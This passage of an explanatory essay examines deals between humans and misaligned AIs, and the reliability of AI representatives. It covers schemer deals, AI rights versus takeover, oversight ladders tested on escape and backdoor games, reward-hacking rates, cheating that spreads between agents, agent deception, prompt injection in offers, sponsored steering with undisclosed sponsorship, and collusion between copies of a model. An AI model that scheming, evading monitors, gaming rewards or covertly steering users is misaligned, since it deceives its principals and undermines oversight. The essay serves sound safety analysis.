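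Impatience has the same effect. Salib and Goldstein suggest that allowing for it would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but an AI that valued each trade 0.1% less than the one before would never reach 5,000. A loss of 0.06% per trade amounts to about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, but only 0.06% if they trade once a year. Fast representatives could therefore help by fitting more trades into the period when human work is still valuable.

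Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could make this period long. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for mathematics. If it is short of electricity, it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve, because people need energy too. So the argument works only if keeping people alive uses little of the AI's scarcest resource and the AI can't build a cheaper replacement for human workers.

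Even if trade became worthless, humans and an AI could both prefer peace because war destroys resources. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from fighting and humans 8%. Humans could still keep up to 28% peacefully, but they would need a way to hold the AI to that split as it grew even stronger.

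Humans might also foresee that the AI will eventually stop needing them. They would then have reason to attack while they could still win, and an AI that expected this would have reason to attack even sooner. Trade could therefore break down long before its gains ran out.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose money or the right to trade if it improved itself without human oversight, bought weapons or hid how it used its computers. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how far it helped the AI escape control. But an AI could use its property to become stronger, so the rights might only postpone a war until humans were sure to lose it. Salib and Goldstein still think the rights would reduce the danger overall, but that judgement depends on their model's assumption that war is almost certain without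 the rights.

### Who could hold a promise for an AI?

Legislators may take years to give AIs such rights, or never do so. Until then, people and organisations that can already sue could act as intermediaries for the AI. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025) propose a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of misaligned AIs. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper focuses on early schemers, which have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and expect more capable models to replace them soon.

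The developer would offer such an AI a donation to the foundation, earmarked for the AI's interests. In return, the AI might reveal that it was misaligned, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. The AI and the trustees would decide together how to spend the money, as long as they did nothing harmful. They might buy computing time for the AI to work out what it values, or give to a cause it cares about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had good enough tools to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

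*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* relies on named individuals instead. The developer would sign ordinary contracts with several people whom the AI trusts, preferably in different countries. Each person would publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer. This gives the developer something in return, which helps make the contract binding. The developer would pay these people if the AI did safe, useful work and its plans for the money were acceptable. They would promise the AI to spend the money as it asked. If the developer refused to pay, they could sue and spend the settlement on the AI's behalf.

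These arrangements ask the AI to trust different things.

| Arrangement | What the AI has to trust |
|---|---|
| Legal rights for AIs | Courts to side with an AI against humans, and legislators not to repeal its rights |
| Foundation | Trustees to serve its interests, and courts to hold them to this unusual duty |
| Earmarked payment in escrow | Nobody to seize the money, and humans to judge its work fairly years later |
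| Named individuals | Those people to keep a promise with no legal force, and courts to enforce ordinary contracts |

An AI that doubted the courts but trusted particular people might prefer the named individuals. One participant in the discussion of that proposal had come to think that most of the credibility would come from people who habitually keep promises, not from legal or cryptographic devices.

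The timing of payment is harder to settle. An AI would rather be paid early, because the developer might go bankrupt or a new government might confiscate the money. Humans would rather pay after they have checked the work. A reader of the proposal argued against paying anything until humans could reliably detect dangerous AIs, which might take decades. Redwood Research suggests paying immediately when an AI can demonstrate an improvement on the spot. Small deals like this would also build a record of kept promises that later AIs could read.

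Some readers disliked the whole approach. One objected that it would leave prominent researchers feeling obliged to an AI that might be manipulating them. Another worried that it would encourage individual researchers to negotiate with misaligned AIs on their own.

### How would either side know?

An AI might doubt that an offer was real even if it trusted the courts and the trustees. Its developer controls nearly everything it sees and can train it on false documents. The developer can also rerun a negotiation until it finds wording that works, and the AI won't remember the earlier attempts. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that a developer could fake an email from a trusted person more easily than a video call. An AI that could browse the internet and talk to people freely would therefore be harder to fool than one that received only filtered text, but it would also be harder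 to monitor.

Some of the things an AI might sell are easier for humans to check than others. If it reports a security flaw, engineers can look for it right away. They may need years to tell whether its safety research is sound, and they could never finish checking a promise not to seize power. Deals therefore seem most practical when the AI sells evidence that humans can check quickly.

An AI may also have no record of its own promise, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model and a deal with one copy isn't automatically passed on to the others. Redwood Research suggests having the AI write a summary of the deal for the developer to include in later prompts, or training the model on documents about the deal. Neither method guarantees that every copy will treat the deal as binding.

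### Bargaining in a sealed box

Some deals fail because one side can't prove what it has without giving it away. For example, a buyer can't judge what an AI's information about a security flaw is worth until the AI describes the flaw, and by then the buyer no longer needs to pay for it.

A "negotiation box" could solve this problem. Each side sends a delegate it trusts, such as a copy of its AI representative, into a sealed computing environment. The buyer's delegate can inspect the flaw and negotiate the price. The box then releases only the agreed terms, or the fact that there is no deal, and erases everything else. Human negotiators can't offer this because they can't choose to forget what they have learned.

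Even the result can leak information. If the delegates can agree on any price from $10.00 to $19.99, they have 1,000 prices to choose from, and a disloyal delegate could use the choice to secretly reveal the answers to about ten yes-or-no questions. Rounding to the nearest dollar would cut this to about three. A human would also have to trust a delegate that might be cleverer than they are.

A related idea replaces the two delegates with a single language model acting as mediator. It would run in secure hardware, a protected part of a chip designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens there. The hardware can also prove cryptographically which program it is running. Both sides would approve the program and send it their true positions, encrypted. The model would propose terms that both could accept, or report that none exist. If the talks failed, neither side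 would learn why the other had refused. Older cryptographic methods can also compare secret positions, but they need a precise formula, while a language model could read conditions in ordinary language and suggest compromises.

Even a mediator that keeps secrets perfectly can't make people tell it the truth, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's result about failed bargains still applies. A negotiation box might do better if the delegates could read each other's code and instructions, because each could then check the other's limit. Both designs would also require the AI to trust that humans had not tampered with the chips, and humans to trust that the AI had not found a way to break into them. Neither design would make either side keep the agreement.

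### ARIA's plan for secure agreements

ARIA, the British research funding agency, hopes to develop tools that would let AI agents make contracts with each other securely and without a middleman, according to its plan *Scaling Trust* (February 2026). An agent might prove that it had deleted confidential data, or bind itself in advance to a course of action. For example, a lender's agent could use someone's financial history to decide on a loan and then prove that it no longer had the information.

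ARIA plans to combine secure hardware, which is practical today, with programmable cryptography, which gives stronger guarantees but is still too slow for many uses. Programmable cryptography includes ways to compute on data while it stays encrypted. The tools would turn a user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, choose a way to carry it out and report back to the user. ARIA leaves it to others to make agents capable and aligned, but expects to make progress on secure agreements even with agents that are neither.

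The programme has nearly £50 million, according to ARIA, and will fund tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena, a physical site in the UK that should open in early 2027. AI agents there will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products, while rival teams win rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier project in which Samuele Marro and his team studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules. The Arena should show which agreements survive attacks by people and today's AI agents, though a far more capable AI might find weaknesses they missed.

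### Four factors that multiply

A 2026 taxonomy groups the barriers to deals with misaligned AIs into four factors: what the AI gains, what the humans gain, how credible the AI's promise is and how credible the humans' is. The factors roughly multiply, so one that is close to zero can prevent a deal however good the others are. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, four scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.41, but lowering one of them to 0.05 reduces the product to 0.03.

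A promise's credibility is rarely zero, so humans can partly make up for weak credibility by offering more. But an AI may find a huge offer harder to believe than a modest one. The people making the offer may also have no right to make it. A company can promise its own money but not a share of the universe on behalf of all humanity, and a government might forbid it to negotiate with a misaligned AI at all. An intermediary that wanted to make large promises would probably need a government's backing.

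### What would the AI charge?

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. A risk-neutral AI would value this chance as highly as a guaranteed half of the universe, so it would want more than half in return for cooperating.

Distrust further raises the share humans must offer. If the AI has a chance *p* of taking everything and thinks humans will keep their promise with probability *q*, humans must offer it more than *p*/*q* of everything. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 80%, they must offer more than 62.5%. With the same *p*, they must offer more than 98% if *q* is 51%, and no offer is large enough if *q* is 50% or lower.

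Deals with weaker AIs can require humans to give up much less. Suppose an early AI has a 1% chance of taking over, a later AI has a 30% chance, and humans otherwise keep control. Humans offer the early AI 3% of the future if they stay in control, and in return it gives up its own attempt and helps reduce the later AI's chance to 20%. Humans then have an 80% chance of staying in control. If the early AI thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their promise, its expected share is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3%, or 1.2%, slightly more than the 1% it expects from trying to take over. Humans' expected share rises from 69% to 77.6%, even if they give the AI the full 3%.

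*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to care less about each extra dollar the more they have. For example, an AI could value wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*). This value never exceeds 1, however much the AI owns, so a 50% chance of taking over the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks humans are 51% likely to pay, an offer of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)), which passes 0.5 when *x* is about $394, or about 10 cents a day as a wage.

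Such training might not work, although developers wouldn't have to achieve a precise level of risk aversion. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would still accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for the work of a very capable AI. However, even a very risk-averse AI would cooperate only if it thought payment was more likely than a successful takeover. If the AI in the example thought humans were only 49% likely to pay, no sum would persuade it.

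## Can people rely on a representative more capable than themselves?

People who can't match a far more capable AI can send a representative that can, but that representative must also be far more capable than they are. They may be unable to follow its reasoning, notice its mistakes or tell when it is lying. They then face the same capability gap with their representative that made the other AI hard to deal with.

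Representatives can be useful despite this circularity objection. Patients who could never judge a surgeon's technique still gain from operations, because surgeons are trying to heal them. An aligned representative would likewise use its skill for its principal, while a counterpart with other goals might use the same skill against the principal. However, people may not be able to tell an aligned representative from one that only seems aligned.

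The same difficulty arises whenever one person acts for another, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the law and economics of such relationships to analyse AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) calls the gap between what a principal intended and what the system does "agency loss". An agent that knows more than its principal does no harm if it shares the principal's goals, but it is dangerous if it hides what it knows and has different goals.

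Careful instructions can't remove the danger completely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that contracts between people usually leave things out, and perhaps always must. For example, a contract for a crop of peas may not state what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. A person instructing a much cleverer representative would probably leave more gaps, because the representative could think of options the person had never considered.

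### Do smarter agents cost their principals more?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people lose more by delegating to smarter agents. His essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to Paul Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, until people no longer control where society is heading. Hanson replies that economists have studied delegation at length and found that agents can earn "agency rents", extra income they get because nobody can see everything they know and do. The economists' models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, yet still predict only modest losses.

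Hanson finds it plausible that losses from agency problems grow roughly in proportion to how much agents do. If agents did twice as much for people, people would lose about twice as much but still gain overall. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers to run a kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better with cleverer ones.

Suppose a representative creates $1,000 of gains a year for its principal and wastes or keeps a tenth of it, leaving $900. A more capable one creates $10,000 and also wastes or keeps a tenth, leaving $9,000. The principal should choose the more capable one. Now suppose the more capable one could also find a way to empty the principal's $500,000 savings account. If the chance of this were above about 1.6% a year, the more capable one would be the worse choice, because the expected loss would exceed the extra $8,100.

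Two researchers reviewed the literature on delegation in 2020, consulted several economists, and concluded that it offers little insight into dangers like the emptied savings account. Most models assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The reviewers contrasted the second assumption with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so people suffocate. Despite a long search, the reviewers found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

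They also pointed out that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI agents could earn ordinary rents, save them, and use them against people much later. Models of delegation estimate how much an agent earns but not what it later does with the money.

A defender of the literature replied that employers often don't know what their staff could do, so economists would have had good reason to model that ignorance if it explained many failures. That seems fair for ordinary jobs. The reviewers thought military security might be a closer comparison, since guards have sometimes killed the rulers they protected. A commenter suggested testing Hanson's example by comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones. Similar rates would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom does little harm.

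Hanson himself lists conditions that make delegation harder, and two would probably apply here. Much of what a representative did would be hidden, especially if it bargained at machine speed inside a sealed negotiation box, and AI agents may coordinate with one another more easily than people do. But developers can copy a good agent cheaply, so competition could stop any one agent from keeping much for itself.

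Hanson's argument therefore works best when principals can see the result and limit their losses. When they can't judge the result, it has the same problem as Christiano's reply to Wei Dai.

### A ladder of checkers

If a person can't check a very capable representative, a slightly weaker AI might be able to. The person would check a modestly capable AI, which would check a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to a representative that could match the counterpart. That way, no checker would have to check an AI much stronger than itself.

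*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how well such a ladder would work. Language models played four games in which one side tries to deceive or evade the other. In Mafia, five villagers look for a killer hiding among them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges who is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from its developer and another plays the monitor trying to stop it.

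The researchers matched stronger and weaker models in both roles and scored them on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games for every one it loses. They then estimated how often checking would succeed if the final AI were 400 points ahead of the first checker in general capability, using the best number of steps for each game. The success rate was 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates were even lower with larger gaps.

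Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. The table below applies the researchers' formula to a gap of 600 points, assuming that skill at checking and at deceiving both rise in line with general capability. The checker's advantage is the number of points by which it would outscore a deceiver of equal general capability at the task.

| Checker's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
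|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 300 points | 15% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| 800 points | 76% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

If checking is no easier than deceiving, a ladder of checkers makes matters worse. With an advantage of 300 points, the best ladder still fails about three times in four. A ladder is dependable only when checking is much easier than deceiving, and then a single checker already succeeds most of the time. People delegating to a strong representative may therefore gain more from choosing deals that are easy to check than from adding checkers.

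Principals would also need a new ladder each time a much stronger counterpart appeared. If each ladder had a 91% chance of working and any failure were permanent, the chance that none had failed would fall below half with the eighth ladder. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control drops to 50%.

These estimates come from simple games between older models that had been told to deceive, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real delegation. In Backdoor Code, for instance, more capable models wrote flaws that worked more often, but they were no better at hiding the working ones. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a trick that fooled one checker might fool the next, and an AI might cooperate with the AI it was supposed to check.

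### How often do today's agents cheat?

A representative can fail its principal without any long-term plan to do so. One way is "reward hacking", which means earning a good score without properly doing the job. For example, a representative rewarded for each deal it closes might accept terms that its principal would hate.

Some AI models cheat far more often than others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison in December 2026 that included 25 scenarios testing for reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time.

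The figures also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, 11% of the time, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok cheated 78% of the time. Neither test measures how often a representative would cheat in ordinary trade, where temptations may be rarer, though a hostile counterpart could create them on purpose.

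The counterpart could also try prompt injection, by hiding instructions in its offers. Gray Swan found that such attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. People who chose Kimi, the best open-weight model, to avoid relying on their counterpart's developer would face a higher risk of prompt injection.

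Some agents also conceal what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a report on risks from advanced AI, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and deceived people. The catalogue doesn't cover tasks that went well, so it can't provide a failure rate. It does suggest that principals can't rely on an agent to report its own misconduct.

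Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test but allowed agents to report the problem. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents could see a record showing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% did. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

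Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the teammate's cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that the system had accepted it.

A bargaining club whose representatives shared records of past deals could have the same problem. Suppose one member's representative discovered that a counterpart's software would pay for work that only looked finished. If the payment appeared in the shared record, other representatives might copy the trick, and the counterpart would have good reason to stop dealing with the whole club. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. But the experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted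 the first cheat in most of them, so cheating might spread more slowly among agents that bargain.

### Small error rates over many deals

A representative has to be consistent as well as honest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

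Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A representative that exchanged written offers would avoid many of these errors, but one that inspected photographs of delivered goods would still be prone to them. The researchers chose questions likely to expose failures, so a typical deal should go wrong less often than these results might suggest.

But a very low error rate can still be too high for someone who makes many deals. Suppose each deal carries a 0.5% chance of a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 deals is

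1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99.3%,

and the principal should expect about five. To have a 95% chance of avoiding serious errors altogether, the representative could make no more than about one in 19,500 deals.

In the earlier example of a thousand two-dollar deals, the gains before mistakes came to $1,890. Five serious errors averaging $378 each would wipe out those gains. If payment software limited the representative's risk to $100 per deal, five errors could cost at most $500, leaving at least $1,390. A cap like this would help far more than a small improvement in the model, as long as it covered everything the representative could give away.

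Errors may also cluster. Suppose that, instead of a separate 0.5% risk on each deal, there were a 0.5% chance that a hidden flaw would spoil all 1,000 deals. The average number of errors would still be five, but 199 of 200 principals would never see one, and the other would lose on every deal. A long record of good service is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

### When both sides use the same model

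The easiest way to get a representative as skilled as an AI counterpart is to use the same model. But the representative would then have the same blind spots as its counterpart, and might favour it.

*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found an early sign of favouritism between AIs. The researchers showed language models two adverts for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product a client should choose. GPT-4 picked the product with the GPT-4 advert 87% to 88% of the time. Human research assistants who compared such adverts preferred GPT-4's only 28% of the time, so quality alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4's preference.

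Using an unrelated model didn't remove the bias. Mixtral, from a different company, preferred GPT-4's adverts even more strongly, choosing them 95% to 96% of the time. The evidence was less clear for summaries of scientific papers, because the human assistants also preferred GPT-4's versions. All of these models are now old, and the human comparison was small.

Even without loyalty to another AI, a representative that prefers AI-written prose could hurt its principal in a similar way. It might favour an advanced AI's offer over a human firm's because of how it was worded. It could reduce this risk by turning every offer into a plain list of prices and terms before comparing them. Researchers have also greatly reduced models' preference for their own writing by targeting their ability to recognise it.

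Deliberate favouritism would be much more dangerous. If a model had goals of its own, copies of it on both sides of a deal might each predict what the other would do and cooperate without exchanging suspicious messages, so checking the conversation would not expose them. The principal would be safer with a somewhat weaker representative from another developer, even if it got slightly worse prices.

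### Would several unrelated models help?

A principal could also have three unrelated models judge each deal separately and follow the majority. If each made a serious error on 0.5% of deals, and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong on about 0.0075% of deals. The chance of at least one serious error in 1,000 deals would fall from 99.3% to about 7%.

But models from different developers make some of the same mistakes. Several failed Kelly and colleagues' question about the steaming mugs, for example. If all three models shared a tenth of their errors, the chance of at least one serious error in 1,000 deals would be about 43%.

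The extra models could still be worth their cost. At $0.05 a deal each, two more would add $100 to the cost of 1,000 deals. Even if the models shared a tenth of their errors, the extra two would prevent more than four of the five serious errors expected from a single model, so they would pay for themselves if a serious error cost more than about $23. Vaid's experiments suggest that each model should judge the deal before seeing the others' decisions, because otherwise one model's mistake could spread to the rest.

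A majority vote is less reassuring when the counterpart is much stronger than all three models, since one well-designed trick might fool them all. The principal could instead require all three to agree and to explain why the deal is safe. This would catch more traps but also reject more good deals. If each model independently rejected 2% of good deals, the principal would miss about 6% of them. That loss is small when each deal is worth $2 and a trap could cost hundreds of dollars, but it is larger when the counterpart offers something valuable and unfamiliar, such as a new medicine, which cautious models might reject because they can't understand it.

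Agreement between the models would not prove that they were aligned either. Developers use similar data and training methods, so their models could develop similar unwanted goals. Using models from different developers would also offer little protection if the counterpart could pay all the developers to ignore wrongdoing.

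## Who might capture the intermediary?

An intermediary is captured when it comes to serve someone other than its principal. For example, a counterpart that paid developers to ignore wrongdoing would have captured their representatives. Capture differs from an unreliable agent's unprompted mistakes and cheating because someone profits from it and so has a reason to cause it. A careless agent might recommend a bad flight on any airline, while an agent captured by one airline would keep recommending that airline. A more capable model should make fewer careless errors, but it may also be better at serving whoever has captured it.

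### When disloyalty pays

An intermediary that cares only about money stays loyal when

reward for disloyalty < chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a seller offers the company behind a representative $3 for steering a customer to a worse product. If the chance of detection is 1% and the penalty is $100, the company expects to lose $1 in penalties and gain $2 overall by accepting. It would stay loyal if the penalty were above $300 or the chance of detection above 3%.

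An AI agent can be captured even if it has no interest in money, because the company that writes its instructions can take the commission and tell the agent what to recommend. Some companies would refuse on principle, so when the condition holds, an intermediary has a reason to be disloyal but may still be loyal.

Large deals are harder to protect, because an intermediary can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion faced a 20% chance of detection, even a penalty that bankrupted it would cost it only $2 billion on average. A counterpart that stood to gain $50 billion from the company's disloyalty could easily offer it $3 billion.

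### Bribing the checker

Representatives often have to check what a counterpart delivers, which gives the counterpart a reason to bribe them. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published 1986) is the standard analysis of this problem. In its model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows when a job is easy but can say it is hard and collect extra pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and the worker would then bribe the supervisor with up to the full extra pay to hide it.

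*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* explains that the owner has to pay the supervisor more for honest reports than the worker would pay for dishonest ones. Tirole concluded that collusion between supervisors and workers can considerably reduce both how hard supervisors work and how much information reaches the owner.

In the earlier example of a thousand two-dollar deals, suppose a tenth of the deliveries have a hidden defect that saves the counterpart $1. The principal would have to pay the representative's provider slightly more than $1 for each defect it reported, or about $100 in all. That is twice what the representative costs to run, but it leaves most of the gains. The provider would also have to prove each defect, since otherwise it could invent defects to collect the reward.

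A counterpart could instead pay the checker not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if checking is cheap and likely to produce information. That should often be true when software inspects files or payments. It is less likely for a new medicine, which might take years of trials to assess.

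### The company that runs the agent

The provider of an AI representative is its most obvious captor, because it already controls the agent. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes "platform agents" from "agent advocates". A platform agent works for a company that stands between its users and the people they deal with, as Amazon does between shoppers and sellers. It can favour the company's own products or those of advertisers, and may come to know its user as well as a close friend does. An agent advocate acts only for its user. It might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, and could block companies from tracking the user online.

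Kapoor and colleagues expect most successful agents to be platform agents unless governments and developers intervene. Large platforms already have the users and the data, they need a return on billions of dollars of AI investment, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Later events fit this forecast. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. OpenAI, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as aspiring to become a platform, offers personal agents called Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A platform-owned agent isn't necessarily disloyal, though, and a company that depends on subscription revenue has a reason to please its users.

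OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Krier defends a similar arrangement, in which an agent obeys the law first, its provider's terms second and its user within those limits. Such limits can stop an agent from helping with fraud, but users then depend on the provider not to set limits that serve its own interests.

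Advertising gives providers a reason to do so. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the free and $8-a-month versions of ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to label them and keep them separate from the model's answers, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). Separate adverts are much easier to ignore than advertising built into an answer. In May, a review of companies' official documents in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that clear labelling was becoming the usual practice.

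### Steering people to sponsored products

Several experiments have tested what would happen if a provider asked its model to favour sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsors but left them free to decide. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

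Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Models that seldom steered users weren't always open about sponsorship. In another test, where users had asked to book with a different airline, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where the researchers checked.

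Users may be able to protect themselves simply by asking for a neutral comparison table first. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user asked for the table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. But the sponsorship instructions were mild, and a provider determined to steer people could tell its model to refuse to make such tables. In a separate test, the same ten models promoted high-interest payday loans to people in financial distress 96% of the time. Maier and colleagues think only developers' safety training could prevent that.

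These studies measured what models recommended but not what people then did. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first, and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

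| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| AI showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| AI tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| AI did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Chatting with an AI made little difference unless the AI was instructed to persuade. The labels didn't reduce its success by a statistically significant amount. Only 22% of the people it openly tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias, and only 15% did when it hid its intentions. The models seem to have succeeded more by describing the other books flatly or with caveats than by praising the sponsored ones.

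The experiment is strong evidence that AI can steer people but weak evidence that steering harms them. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, those the AI had steered were about as likely to keep the book as everyone else. Most of those who kept it didn't change their minds after learning about the sponsorship. The stakes were low, and a sponsored book could be just as good as any other, whereas a flight at twice the price is more clearly a loss.

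Steering can also happen before an agent recommends anything. Suppose a sponsored laptop has the best screen but a poor battery. An assistant could ask detailed questions about screens and never mention batteries, and an honest recommendation based on the answers would favour the sponsor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this method in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often it harms real shoppers. A comparison table might not help, because it could also leave out battery life.

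General-purpose assistants don't necessarily behave this way by default. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes them as poor salespeople, because they may show a buyer rival products or say that nothing in a shop meets the buyer's needs. It recommends that merchants use separate sales agents that openly work for them. In Wu and Salvi's experiments, the steering came from the model operator's instructions. So a representative's loyalty depends heavily on who writes its instructions and whether anyone else can read them.

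### Those who control access

A loyal representative is of little use if it can't reach the people its principal wants to deal with, and whoever controls that access can demand favours in return. If a shopping site admitted only agents that agreed to show its own products first, an agent's provider would have to choose between its users' interests and their access to the site.

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles to limit this power. "Delegation" is a user's right to send an agent. "Transparency" requires agents to say what they are doing and for whom, and platforms to say how they treat agents. "Proportional restriction" allows a platform to limit agents only to prevent a specific harm, and by the mildest means that works. For example, if agents were overloading a website, it might have to try limiting how often each one could visit before banning them all.

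Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows why the principles depend on one another. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Without a right of delegation, an agent that is transparent about its identity may be banned.

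Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. An appeals court overturned that order on 4 August (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under computer-hacking laws, because Perplexity's users were accessing Amazon themselves, with the assistant's help. The ruling undercut the emerging rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. But according to Retail Insight Network, the court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no general rule for AI agents.

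Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity in September that relies more on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of it but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, as reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

Winning in court doesn't guarantee access either. In September Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse, saying that it browsed without identifying itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon argues that services that buy things for customers should respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's.

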